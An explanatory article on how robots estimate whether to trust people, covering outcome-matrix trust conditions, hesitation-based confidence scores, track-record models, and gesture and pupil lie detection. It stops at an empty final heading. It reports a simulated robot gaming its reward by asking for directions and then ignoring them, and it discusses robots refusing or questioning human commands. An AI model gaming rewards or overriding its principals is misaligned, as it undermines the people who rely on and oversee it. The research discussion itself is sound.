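# Robots that read people's emotions to decide whom to trust

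## What does it mean for a robot to trust a person?

An embodied assistant is an AI system with a physical body and sensors that helps people, such as a home robot that fetches and tidies, a care robot on a hospital ward or a guide robot in an airport. It takes orders and information from whoever is near it, and some of those people will be mistaken or lying. Roboticists have therefore started to give robots an estimate, called artificial trust, of how far the robot can rely on a particular person. The number that expresses this estimate is a trust score. Some designs base part of the score on affect recognition, the automatic inference of a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice or heart rate.

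A robot trusts a person when it relies on that person in a situation where the person's action could cause a loss. This kind of trust involves no warmth or loyalty. The loss usually falls on someone other than the robot, such as the owner of a house whose front door it has opened. A guide robot with an outdated map can follow a passer-by's directions or ignore them. A care robot can obey or refuse a command to leave the room, and it can believe or doubt a report that the patient has already eaten. It may also have to decide whether to hand over a kitchen knife, open the door to a caller, or call an ambulance because someone says the patient needs one. A robot can't prevent all harm by refusing everyone, because in an emergency the refusal may cause harm.

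Suppose a home robot controls the lock on an elderly woman's medicine cabinet. A visitor it has never met hurries into the kitchen, wide-eyed and breathing fast, and asks it to unlock the cabinet, saying the woman has chest pain in the next room and needs her tablets. The visitor may be telling the truth, or may want to steal the opioid painkillers in the cabinet. The visitor could be frightened in either case.

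### Competence and honesty

Whether the robot should unlock the cabinet depends partly on the visitor's competence, which here means knowing which tablets the woman takes and how many. It also depends on the visitor's honesty or goodwill: whether there is a woman with chest pain at all, and whether the visitor means her well. Psychologists make a similar distinction. In a 1995 account, Mayer and colleagues based trust on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability corresponds to competence, and the other two together correspond to honesty or goodwill. The account is among the most influential, according to *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026).

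A robot should respond differently when it doubts a person's competence than when it doubts their honesty. Vinanzi and colleagues describe a robot that helps someone set a table and learns that the person often drops dishes. The robot can offer to carry the plates and leave the cutlery to its partner. Doubts about competence are often this narrow, and the robot can work around them. At a medicine cabinet, it could read the label aloud and release a single dose, but those measures would do much less to stop a thief.

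It is hard to use a person's behaviour to judge their integrity and capability separately. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which people working with a robot could collect points for a shared task or for themselves. The researchers took shared points as a sign of integrity and individual points as a sign of selfishness. They also noted that individual points might show capability, because collecting them takes skill. Collecting individual points could therefore lower a robot's estimate of a person's integrity while raising its estimate of their capability.

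### How trust entered robotics

Most research on trust between people and robots has studied what makes people trust the machine. Alan Wagner also studied robots' trust in people in his doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, *The Role of Trust and Relationships in Human-Robot Social Interaction* (2009). In *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) published a test that a robot could run to determine whether a situation calls for trust. They define trust as one party's belief that another party will act in a way that reduces a risk the first has taken on. The first party is the trustor and the second is the trustee. Older definitions describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) explain in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that they preferred "risk" because it has a more precise computational meaning.

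The test works on an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses for every pair of actions. Wagner and Arkin illustrate it with the trust fall, the game in which one person leans backwards and another is supposed to catch them. For the person who leans, a catch is worth 6, a fall is worth −6, and staying upright is worth 0 whatever the catcher does. Trust requires five conditions:

1. The trustee does not act before the trustor, so the trustor cannot know what the trustee will do.
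2. If the trustor takes the trusting action, the result depends on the trustee by more than some minimum amount. Here the gap is 6 − (−6) = 12.
3. If the trustor declines, the result does not depend on the trustee, or hardly does. Here it is 0 either way.
4. The trustor does best if the trustee keeps trust, worse by not trusting, and worst if the trustee breaks trust: 6 > 0 > −6.
5. The trustor believes, with a probability above some threshold, that the trustee will keep trust.

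The first four conditions describe the situation, so a robot can check them without knowing anything about the person's character. But the result depends on payoffs and thresholds that someone has to choose. With one set of these numbers, Wagner and Arkin's algorithm classified the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, as not requiring trust. Raising one payoff from 8 to 9 and adjusting the thresholds reversed the result.

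People's judgements follow the conditions fairly well. Wagner and colleagues gave 128 online participants short stories about investing, finding a way out or hiring someone. In 93% of responses to stories that met the conditions, participants agreed that trust was involved. Agreement fell to 66% for stories written as cases without trust. Wagner and Robinette's *Towards Robots that Trust* reports a correlation of 0.592 between the conditions and people's judgements for the stories, and 0.406 in a second experiment with mazes. These results are about recognising situations that involve trust. They don't show whether a robot can tell a reliable person from an unreliable one, which the fifth condition covers.

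For that the 2018 paper uses a standard formula for risk:

R = Σ L · p

Here L is the loss if the trustee acts in a given way, p is the probability that the trustee will do so, and the sum runs over the possible actions. If the chance that the catcher steps aside is 0.1, the risk R of leaning back is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. The robot then compares R with a number representing its aversion to that kind of risk. Because p combines competence and honesty, a catcher who is too weak and one who does not care can have the same p, although a robot might want to treat them differently.

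The robot can estimate the probability from a long history with the person. For strangers, Wagner and colleagues suggest using appearance. In the trust fall, the catcher may look too young or too old, or may be laughing or inattentive. Treating laughter as evidence of poor motivation is a simple example of what emotion-based designs do. Wagner also trained a robot to predict people's behaviour from their uniforms, using Halloween costumes to imitate doctors, police officers and fire fighters, and later used the same method to form first estimates of trust in a game.

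In *Developing robots that recognize when they are being trusted* (2013), Wagner applied the framework to a live investment game between a robot and a person. In such a game, one player hands over money, the money grows, and the other player decides how much to return. By the early 2020s, researchers were using the term "artificial trust" for a robot's trust in a person, and "natural trust" for the robot's estimate of how far people trust it. Samuele Vinanzi, a roboticist at Sheffield Hallam University, wrote about the idea for general readers in *In Robots We Trust* (2025). The university's announcement of the book raises a contentious question: if robots could decide whether to trust their human partners, should they have the right to question our commands?

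Emotion is still a minor part of this research. Vinanzi and colleagues started from 1,916 search results and kept 101 papers, published between 2013 and 2023, that built a mathematical model of trust and tested it. In 40 of them, a robot judged a person's trustworthiness; 17 of those used the person's performance at the task, and fewer used behavioural cues. One of the papers tried to estimate trustworthiness from facial features. Just over half of the 101 tested their models only in computer simulation, without real-world difficulties such as poorly lit faces.

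### From signal to action

The robot at the medicine cabinet has no record of the visitor's past behaviour. If it relies on emotion instead, it has to make several inferences in a row. It infers a visible expression or a state of bodily arousal from a sensor signal, then an emotion from that, and then the person's intention or reliability from the emotion. It turns the result into a trust score and uses the score to choose an action. An error at any step carries through to the decision about whether to unlock the cabinet.

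A robot can misread a person's emotions because the signal is poor. In a dim kitchen, for example, if a visitor has half turned away and a boiling kettle covers their voice, the software might mistake a squint for a frown.

A robot that correctly detects a visitor's facial movements and racing pulse still has to identify the emotion. Researchers often describe feelings on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how calm or activated the person is. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, and joyful excitement is high in arousal too. A fast pulse may also mean only that the visitor ran up the stairs. Scientists also dispute how well facial movements show what a person feels. Software trained on observers' labels learns to predict perceived emotion, which is what observers say the visitor seems to feel. It can do that well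 and still be wrong about felt emotion, which is what the visitor would report feeling.

Even if the robot is right that the visitor is afraid, the fear could have different causes. An honest visitor would be afraid for the woman, a thief would be afraid of getting caught, and some people would be afraid of the robot. Detecting fear perfectly would not distinguish these cases, so better cameras cannot solve this problem. Fear may be relevant to competence instead, since an honest person who panics can pick up the wrong box.

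The next step turns such guesses into a score. A score of 0.4 might reflect doubt about the visitor's motives or doubt about the dose, and the number alone does not show which. Finally, somebody has to decide what a robot with a score of 0.4 should do. The two simplest choices, unlocking and refusing, can each go wrong:

| | The visitor is honest | The visitor is a thief |
|---|---|---|
| The robot unlocks the cabinet | The woman gets her tablets | Miss: the thief gets the painkillers |
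| The robot refuses | False alarm: the woman goes without | The painkillers stay where they are |

A false alarm occurs when the robot judges a trustworthy person untrustworthy, and a miss occurs when it judges an untrustworthy person trustworthy. Declining was safe in the trust fall, but it is not safe here, because the result of refusing depends on whether the visitor told the truth. The cabinet case therefore fails Wagner and Arkin's third condition. They call a situation "forced trust" when every available action carries this kind of risk. The problem would be easier if the robot had more options, such as calling an ambulance and speaking to the woman before opening the cabinet.

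How often each error occurs depends on the base rate, which is how common lying or bad intent is among the people the robot judges. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who make such a request are thieves, and the robot correctly distrusts 80% of thieves but wrongly distrusts 10% of honest people. It would turn away 8 thieves and 99 honest people. More than nine in ten of those it refuses would be honest, even though it judges most thieves and most honest people correctly.

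### What robots sense in 2026

Some home robots already have the hardware for the start of this chain. In 2026, the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs is selling a puppy-like companion called LilMilo for US$800. According to the maker's product description in WiFi HiFi, it recognises facial expressions and gestures, identifies voices, and responds to the warmth and pressure of touch. TechRadar's *Ecovacs' new launch nearly made me cry during my CES booth tour* (2026) describes a camera in its nose and a microphone in its ear. Recognising an expression may not tell the robot what its owner feels, since a person can smile without being happy.

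Other makers promise more. The Chinese company UBTech launched a humanoid, the Uworld U1, which Mehrotra (2026) describes in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* as able to recognise emotions and learn routines. KrASIA's *UBTech's Uworld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* adds that the robot combines an "emotion-interaction large model" with long-term memory, and that UBTech plans to donate 100 customised robots in 2026 to groups including older people whose children have left home. XJTLU's *'Cyber panda' to offer emotional support* (2026) says that An'an, a robot panda, analyses vocal tone and facial expression together, and credits it with "active understanding" of people's feelings. An'an was an honouree in the CES Innovation Awards, but this doesn't show how often its readings are right.

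The Familiar, a furry companion robot from a team led by former iRobot head Colin Angle, was still a prototype when it was unveiled in May 2026 (Banino, 2026, *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*). According to Gadget Review's *New Pet Robot Uses Local AI Learning to Evolve With Your Family*, the robot uses its cameras and microphones to track changes in mood through the day.

These are descriptions of what the robots are supposed to do. To show that a robot can read emotions, its maker would have to compare its readings with what many different people reported feeling, in ordinary rooms, and publish the errors. Using the readings to decide whom to believe would need further evidence, because the makers offer these robots for company and comfort. Physical help at home is at an early stage too. 1X's NEO home robot has hands that sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026),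 in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

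## How does a robot calculate how far to trust someone?

The robot at the medicine cabinet has never met the visitor, so it can judge only how the visitor behaves during the request. A robot that has been in a family's home for a year could also use its memory of what happened when it relied on each person. Roboticists have built working versions of both approaches for lower-stakes tasks, namely asking passers-by for directions and looking for a hidden sticker.

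### Scoring the doubt in someone's speech

*Can a Robot Trust You?* (Dorbala, Srinivasan and Bera, 2020) describes a robot that asks people for directions and scores how sure they sound. Earlier systems for following spoken directions assumed that the speaker knew where the target was. But many people in a shopping mall or theme park don't know the place well, and being asked for directions can make them anxious, which leads to mistakes. The researchers use hesitation and other "affective" cues, or outward signs of what the speaker feels, to estimate the speaker's competence, not to detect lies.

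The calculation has three steps:

1. Software turns the directions into symbols by picking out direction words in order: U for straight on, L for left, R for right and D for back. "Go straight and take the second left" becomes U, U, L, because the robot has to pass one junction before it turns.
2. The robot lowers a symbol's confidence score wherever it detects doubt. It multiplies the score by 0.5 for hesitation, such as "err" or a pause, by 0.75 if the speaker corrects themselves, and by 0.5 for words such as "maybe" or "I think".
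3. It averages the scores of all the symbols to get a trust score for the speaker.

In one of the paper's examples, a speaker tells the robot to go straight, then says "next left, and umm no-no take a right". The speaker shows no doubt about going straight, so that symbol keeps a score of 1.0. The turn comes with a hesitation and a self-correction, so its score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The speaker's trust score is (1.0 + 0.375) / 2, or about 0.69. (The formula printed in the paper is garbled, but the text describes an average.) With separate scores, a robot could also go straight as directed and then ask someone else before turning.

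### Learning how far to trust people in a building

The robot also has its own trust value, between 0 and 1, for the people in a particular place. In an office, most people know the layout, so a trusting robot can save time by asking fewer of them. In a mall, a sceptical robot might do better. Dorbala and colleagues set this value using reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward.

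They trained the robot in simulated corridors where people walked up and down. Whenever it reaches a junction or a person, a learned rule called a policy takes in the directions received so far, their confidence scores, and the number of people asked and junctions passed. The policy then picks one of five actions, which are the four directions and asking for help, together with one of ten trust values. Four rewards and penalties shape what it learns:

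- The robot loses points if it passes someone without asking when it has asked too few people, or if it tries to ask when nobody is there.
- It gains points for reaching the target.
- It loses points for every junction beyond the shortest route.
- It gains points for following directions, and more of them the closer its own trust value is to the speaker's confidence score.

The researchers arrived at this list by trial and error. At first the robot did nothing but ask people for directions. After they corrected that, it asked and then ignored the answers. A large reward for following directions made it gullible, so they added the reward for matching its trust value to the speaker's score.

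After 10,000 training steps, the policy earned far more reward than a robot acting at random. Its trust value settled at about 0.5, the average confidence score of the simulated people. But the researchers had rewarded the robot for matching those scores, so this result is not evidence that the scores were a good guide to the route. Comparing the policy with a robot that followed directions and ignored hesitation would be more informative than comparing it with a random one.

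The simulation also can't show that hesitant people give worse directions, because it assumes part of that link. Each simulated person's confidence depends on how close they are to the goal, following a bell-shaped curve, so people near the goal sound surer. In real life, someone can work next door to a clinic and never have noticed it, and someone who knows the way can hesitate while working out how to explain it clearly.

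The paper is also inconsistent about what the robot's trust value means, describing a robot with a low value as gullible in one place and as sceptical in another. An engineer who picked the wrong meaning would build a robot that did the opposite of what the designers wanted.

Dorbala and colleagues then tried the system on a real robot in their laboratory. They asked people to give trustworthy directions in one experiment and untrustworthy ones in another. These people were following instructions, so the trial doesn't show how people sound when they really don't know the way. The paper gives no success rates and refers readers to a video. The researchers acknowledge that noisy audio can lead to a wrong trust score.

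### Do hesitant people make more mistakes?

Psychologists have tested a similar idea on eyewitnesses. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, showed 56 people a film of a staged assault and interviewed them immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. They analysed 5,918 statements, about 74% of them correct, and counted signs of effort to remember in each. The table compares their findings with the closest cues in the robot's scoring rule.

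| Cue | Robot multiplies confidence by | Change in the odds that a witness is right |
|---|---|---|
| "I think", "maybe" | 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| A pause of more than two seconds | 0.5 | × 0.84 |
| "Uh", "hm" | 0.5 | × 1.10 |
| A false start or self-correction | 0.75 | No clear relation |

Statements with doubtful words or long pauses are modestly more likely to be wrong. If a statement has a 74% chance of being right, one "maybe" lowers that to about 67%. These figures already account for how confident the witnesses said they were, so a robot without such ratings might learn somewhat more from the same words.

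The evidence for the other cues is weaker. Witnesses said "uh" slightly more often in correct statements. Earlier research is mixed. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* describes two experiments in which pauses, doubtful words and fillers such as "uhm" were signs of errors by honest witnesses. People may say "uh" to show that they haven't finished speaking. False starts did not predict mistakes, but restarting a sentence is different from changing "left" to "right". In the worked example, an "umm" and a self-correction, the two cues with the least support here, removed most of the turn's score.

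People hesitate for many reasons other than ignorance. *Automatic Identification of Non-Meaningful Body-Movements and What It Reveals About Humans* (2017) cites research in which the length of an utterance accounted for 77% of the variation in disfluency (breaks in the flow of speech). A passer-by who carefully describes a long route could therefore get a lower score than one who waves a hand and says "over there". *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) quotes the psychologists Corley and Stewart on how hard it is to tell from a recording why a speaker was disfluent. The scoring rule also makes no allowance for people who stammer.

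Signs of doubt also differ between groups. In *Learning Multimodal Cues of Children's Uncertainty* (2024), girls showed uncertainty more often through filled pauses such as "um", while boys more often smiled or moved their shoulders. A robot that listened only for "um" would miss more of the boys' doubt than of the girls'.

Some newer speech systems are more cautious. *ArguScale* (2026), a system that analyses live conversations, marks hesitation only after the second disfluency in a speaker's turn, because people often pause to find a word. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) measures timing, pitch and loudness directly instead of relying on counts of "um" from automatic transcripts, which may be unreliable.

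Even a perfect measure of confidence would be a limited guide to accuracy. Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, asked 40 students to learn Lithuanian words, say the translations aloud and rate their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Loudness was a weaker guide than confidence, as louder answers were more often correct but the correlation was only 0.12. Rising pitch had a similarly weak link to lower confidence. Confident students spoke more slowly, although the researchers had expected them to speak faster.

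Practice can also make people surer of their mistakes. In Gustafsson and colleagues' study, some witnesses wrote down their memories four times between the interviews. Their confidence in incorrect statements rose by about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, but their confidence in correct ones did not rise significantly. Similarly, a receptionist who has given visitors the same wrong directions for years may sound very sure of them.

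Fluent directions can also be too vague to use, and a score based on hesitation would not detect this. In *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 people gave directions to a robot and often left out precise details of place or time. The robot found its target 72% of the time with their directions and 78% of the time with more detailed instructions written by software, although its success rate over whole episodes was slightly higher with the human directions (23% against 20%).

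A robot trained on listeners' judgements of honesty could also learn to treat unsure speakers as liars. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) reports that people judge both qualities from the same features of speech melody.

### Keeping a record of each person

A track record avoids these problems because it uses the results of a person's advice, regardless of how the person sounded. Massimiliano Patacchiola and Angelo Cangelosi published a model of this kind in 2016. In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues extended the model and built it into Pepper, a humanoid robot.

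The test copies an experiment with 90 children aged three to five. Each child watched a video in which an adult advised someone looking for a sticker hidden in one of two boxes. Some adults were helpers, who always pointed to the right box, and others were trickers, who always pointed to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from trickers. The original researchers linked this to theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have beliefs and intentions different from one's own.

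In the robot's version, a person puts a sticker in one of two places on a table and advises Pepper where to look. The robot learns about the person as follows:

1. It stores images of the person's face so that it can recognise them later.
2. For six practice rounds, it follows the person's advice whatever it is, checks whether the sticker is there and stores the result.
3. It uses these results to build a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, for that person. The network connects what the person believes, where the person points, what the robot believes and where the robot looks.
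4. When the person next gives advice, the robot calculates the probability that the sticker is in each place and looks in the likelier one.

The probabilities come from counting. If a person has chosen place *a* N<sub>a</sub> times and place *b* N<sub>b</sub> times, the estimated probability of *a* is:

θ = N<sub>a</sub> / (N<sub>a</sub> + N<sub>b</sub>)

The same arithmetic can track how often someone is right. If a neighbour has given good advice in five of six rounds, the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83. A mistake in the next round lowers it to 5/7, or 0.71, and good advice in the round after that raises it to 6/8, or 0.75. A single result matters less as the record grows. After good advice in 50 of 60 rounds, one mistake lowers the estimate only from 0.83 to 0.82.

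Pepper's network combines several such estimates. After six rounds, the robot assigned cautious probabilities of 0.65 to a place a helper pointed to and 0.35 to a place a tricker pointed to, so it looked in the other place when a tricker pointed. A person who always lies is therefore as useful to this robot as one who always tells the truth, while someone who answers at random is of no use.

Vinanzi and colleagues convert the result into a trust score, T, from −1 for a complete tricker to +1 for a complete helper. They take the probability p that the person will give correct advice, which in their network ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and rescale it:

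T = 4p − 2

After six rounds with a helper, p was 0.62, which gives a trust score of 0.48. With a tricker, p was 0.38 and the score was −0.48.

The network includes the person's belief so that the robot can tell a trick from an honest mistake. But the version that succeeded treats all wrong advice as deception, recording that the person knew where the sticker was and pointed elsewhere. This is reasonable in a game where the person has just placed the sticker, and the test included no honest mistakes because participants were instructed to help or to trick every time. At home, a grandfather who misremembered where he had left his glasses would get the same record as a liar. The researchers also built a version that imitates younger children by assuming people always point where they believe the sticker is, and the trickers fooled it.

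### Strangers and people who change

A robot has no track record for someone it has just met, so Vinanzi and colleagues have it judge a stranger from its memories of other people. The robot draws five remembered episodes and adds a mirror image of each, with the sticker in the other place, to make an imaginary record of ten. Recent and surprising events have more influence on this record. For example, if someone who has always been honest suddenly tricks the robot, it may copy that memory two or three times before drawing the sample. It also drops the least important memories.

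The researchers tested this in simulation with groups of eight people, ranging from all helpers to all trickers. Robots that had met mostly helpers tended to trust the next stranger, while those that had met mostly trickers tended not to. If past visitors are a fair sample of future ones, this gives the robot a rough estimate of how likely a stranger is to help. But the robot may also distrust an honest visitor because others tricked it, and if it has met only kind relatives, it will trust the first thief it meets.

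People who change are also difficult for the robot to judge. Pepper keeps updating its record, but its trust score changes sign only when bad results outnumber good ones. If someone helps six times and then starts to lie, the robot does not distrust them until the seventh lie. A thief could exploit this by helping with small things first. An honest person can also become unreliable, for example when illness affects their memory.

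The robot also has to find out whether the advice was good. Pepper can look for the sticker, but the medicine-cabinet robot might never learn whether the woman had chest pain. If it refuses the visitor, it may get no evidence about whether refusing was right.

The two methods fail in different situations:

| | Doubt in speech | Track record |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot needs | Clear audio, and cues that go with mistakes | A way to recognise people and check results |
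| First meeting | It gives a score at once | It has to rely on memories of other people |
| Nervous expert | The score is too low | The score rises as good results build up |
| Fluent liar | The score is too high | The score falls once the robot discovers enough lies |
| Person who changes | The score changes only if their speech does | The score changes slowly |

A track record is better evidence than speech cues for someone the robot meets regularly, provided the robot can check the results. Speech cues are most useful with strangers, where a doubtful "I think" is a good reason for the robot to ask someone else. Neither method would be enough to decide whether to unlock a cabinet for an unknown visitor.

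### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer work deals with some of these weaknesses. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, designed a simulated agent that expects its adviser's reliability to change, for example because the adviser is tired. The agent does not know how good the adviser is, so it considers several possible types. Each type has a number λ, and the probability that an adviser suggests a particular action is proportional to:

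exp(λ × Q)

Here Q is the value of the action. An adviser with λ = 0 suggests actions at random, and one with a high λ nearly always suggests the best action.

In one of the paper's examples, three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3. A random adviser suggests each of them a third of the time, while a good adviser, with λ = 5, suggests the best one more than 99% of the time. The agent knows these values and starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely. If the adviser suggests the best action, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to about 75%. A second suggestion of the best action raises it to about 90%. If the second suggestion is the middle action instead, the probability drops from 75% to about 6%, because a good adviser would hardly ever suggest it.

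To allow for change, the agent assumes that the adviser may switch type at each step. With a 5% chance of switching, a 90% belief that the adviser is the good type falls to 86% after one step without new advice. Old evidence therefore counts for less, and the agent can notice a change sooner than it would by simple counting, but it also becomes less sure of advisers who have not changed.

In a simulated game of tag, an agent without advice scored −10.7 on average, where higher is better. Agents that followed a mediocre adviser's suggestions without modelling reliability did worse, scoring between −12.7 and −13.7. The agent that learned the adviser's reliability scored −8.0. It can also ask for advice, with a penalty for each request to discourage it from asking too often. But the model assumes that the adviser shares the agent's goal, and the worst adviser it can represent gives random advice,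 not deliberately bad advice.

Carolina Centeio Jorge's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), argues that the qualities that make someone trustworthy depend on the task. If success depends only on arriving on time, punctuality may be all that matters. The person also has to be willing to do the task, and people weigh its rewards against the time and effort it takes. The thesis recommends asking people directly about their competence and willingness as a way for a robot to get better information. This could work well with a colleague, but a thief would say whatever made the robot trust them.

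Robots that use language models need some defence against bad advice too. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in real and simulated buildings of ReasonNav, a navigation system that reads signs and asks people for directions. Wrong directions can severely reduce a language model's success. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave language models route advice on two simulated grids. The models reached the goal in 78.8% of runs with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. In a further test on 96 maps, misleading advice lowered the success of two older models by 19 and 14 percentage points compared with no advice, even though they could see the whole map and all the rewards.

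A language model may also judge people without being given a formula for trust. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) describes tests in which models rated how far they would trust people in several scenarios, such as a senior manager at work. The models trusted people more when the descriptions made them seem competent, benevolent and honest. The researchers also tested whether a person's age, gender and religion affected the ratings, since a robot could learn such biases along with its sense of who is reliable.

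*CATWAY* (2026) focuses on the instruction, using a language model to estimate the probability that it is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. An instruction is unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority to give it. The robot then carries out the instruction, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The operator sets the penalties: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one.

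Suppose the visitor's request is either clear or unsafe, and the right decision costs nothing. If the chance that it is unsafe is 10%, the expected costs are:

- Unlock the cabinet: 0.1 × 20 = 2
- Ask a question: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1
- Refuse: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

The robot should therefore ask. With these penalties, it would unlock the cabinet only if the chance of an unsafe request were below about 5%, and refuse only if that chance were above 60%. An operator could set a higher penalty for refusing when someone may be having a heart attack. Asking has a higher penalty when the request is unsafe because a person who insists may talk the robot into complying.

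## Can a robot tell from behaviour that someone is lying or will cheat?

A robot that listens for hesitation can miss a fluent liar, and a stranger has no track record to check. Researchers have therefore looked for behaviour that reveals dishonesty at a first meeting, such as gestures, slow answers and widening pupils. Several of their systems detect lies better than chance in the laboratory. But if most of what people tell a robot at home is true, the same error rates would mean that most of the statements it flagged as lies were true.

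### Gestures and selfish choices

David DeSteno, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and his colleagues tested whether strangers' gestures show how they will treat each other over money. They put 86 students into pairs to talk for five minutes, either face to face or by typed messages. Each pair then played a game that nobody had told them about. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each to the partner if given away. If both gave away everything, each earned $8. A player who kept all four and received four earned $12, and the partner got nothing.

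The students also guessed how many tokens their partners would give. Those who had talked face to face guessed about 37% more accurately, so they had picked up something useful from seeing and hearing the other person. To find out what it was, the researchers counted 12 kinds of behaviour on video. No single one predicted how many tokens a student gave. But students gave less if they often touched their hands, touched their faces, crossed their arms and leaned back. "There's no one golden-cue," DeSteno said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who (and What) Can You Trust?*

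The effect was small. Students made about 11 of these gestures each, and every four additional gestures were associated with giving 0.15 fewer tokens. The researchers also chose the four gestures partly because they were associated with low giving in these same students, and a set chosen that way can fit one group by chance.

They ran a second experiment with Nexi, a humanoid robot. They used a robot because people make many gestures without noticing, so even trained actors can't control them reliably (MIT Media Lab, *Human-Robot Trust*). Sixty-four people each talked for ten minutes with Nexi, which hidden operators controlled. Nexi made the four gestures with about half of the people and other gestures with the rest. People who saw the four gestures trusted Nexi less but liked it just as much. Those who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer.

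The Nexi experiment shows that these gestures make people suspicious, but not that people who make them are selfish, which a robot would need to know to judge a visitor. The students in the first experiment weren't hiding a plan while they talked, because they didn't yet know about the game, and they broke no promise by keeping tokens. Some of the four gestures are also known signs of unease, which an honest visitor may feel.

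Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013), in *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, built software at MIT that uses the four gestures to predict how many tokens a person will give. Human coders had marked the start and end of every gesture in videos of 112 students. From this, the software used how often and for how long each student and their partner made the gestures. The researchers trained it on all the students but one, used it to predict the remaining student's choice, and repeated this for every student.

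| Method | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Software that also uses the order of gestures | 0.71 |
| Software without the order | 0.74 |
| Guessing two tokens every time | 0.83 |
| The students' own guesses | 1.00 |
| Guessing at random | 1.46 |

The software beat the students, but so did guessing two tokens every time. Using the gestures improved on that guess by only 0.12 of a token. Even this figure may be too high, because 20 of the 56 pairs came from the study in which DeSteno's team had found the four gestures, and because Lee and colleagues tested the software on the same students they had used to choose the sequences of gestures.

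Removing the partner's gestures made the software's predictions worse, and had a larger effect than removing the student's own. A person's generosity may therefore depend partly on how the other party behaves. A robot that seems cold or suspicious could cause some of the selfishness it is meant to predict.

Another team then failed to find the effect. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes. Each student then chose, for each partner, whether to keep $3 or pass it on, in which case the partner received double. The researchers counted the same four gestures, using instructions from DeSteno. Students who kept the money from both partners averaged a gesture score of 5.1, and those who shared with both averaged 4.7. The difference was far smaller than the variation within each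 group, and the gestures didn't predict anyone's choice.

The students correctly guessed how a partner had treated them 109 times out of 206, no better than chance, which would give about 108. The larger groups and the all-or-nothing choice may explain part of the difference from DeSteno's result. But a home robot would meet people in far more varied situations than those in these two experiments, so the four gestures are a poor basis for a trust score.

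### Measuring the pupil

Another approach assumes that lying takes mental effort, because a liar has to invent a believable story and keep it consistent. Mental effort makes the pupils widen slightly, so a robot that can measure them might detect that effort.

In 2021, researchers in Italy built this idea into a card game led by iCub, a humanoid robot. They used cards with imaginative, cartoon-like pictures, and the game went as follows:

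1. The player draws six cards, memorises one as the secret card and lays them all face down.
2. iCub points to each card in turn. The player picks it up and describes it, truthfully for five cards and deceitfully for the secret one.
3. Glasses with a built-in eye tracker measure the player's pupils. iCub averages the readings over each description.
4. iCub names the card with the widest average pupil as the secret card. The player confirms or corrects this.
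5. The player draws six new cards and decides freely whether to lie about each one. iCub compares each new average with the player's earlier averages for true and false descriptions, and chooses the closer.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a player's pupils widened by an average of 0.10 mm for true descriptions in the first round and by 0.40 mm for the false one. A reading of 0.30 mm in the second round is closer to the false value (0.10 mm away) than to the true average (0.20 mm away), so iCub would label the description a lie.

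The researchers analysed 34 players. In the first round, called calibration, iCub found the secret card 88.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for guessing. But iCub could rely on exactly one of the six descriptions being false, so it only had to find the widest reading.

The second round was closer to real life, because iCub had no advance information about how many descriptions would be lies. Players gave false descriptions of 45% of the cards. The robot labelled 70.8% of the descriptions correctly, while a robot that labelled every description true would have scored about 55%. When iCub labelled a description a lie, it was right 73.6% of the time (its precision), and it caught 57% of the lies (its recall).

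Lies were also easier to detect in the game than they would be in a kitchen. Players wore the eye tracker on their heads, and the researchers closed the blinds and used artificial light to keep the brightness steady. Pupils respond strongly to light, and also widen with stress and excitement. A frightened visitor who runs from a bright hall into a dim kitchen could have wide pupils from both the dim light and the stress while telling the truth.

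The instructions also made it hard to separate lying from inventing. iCub told players to describe the secret card in a "deceitful and creative way" and the others just as they saw them. Inventing a picture takes effort even when it deceives no one, so a player making up a bedtime story might show the same pupil widening. The researchers suggested using the game to measure creative thinking. They also suggested that a care robot could check whether a patient had taken their pills, but falsely answering "yes" takes much less invention than describing an imaginary picture.

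### When lies are rare

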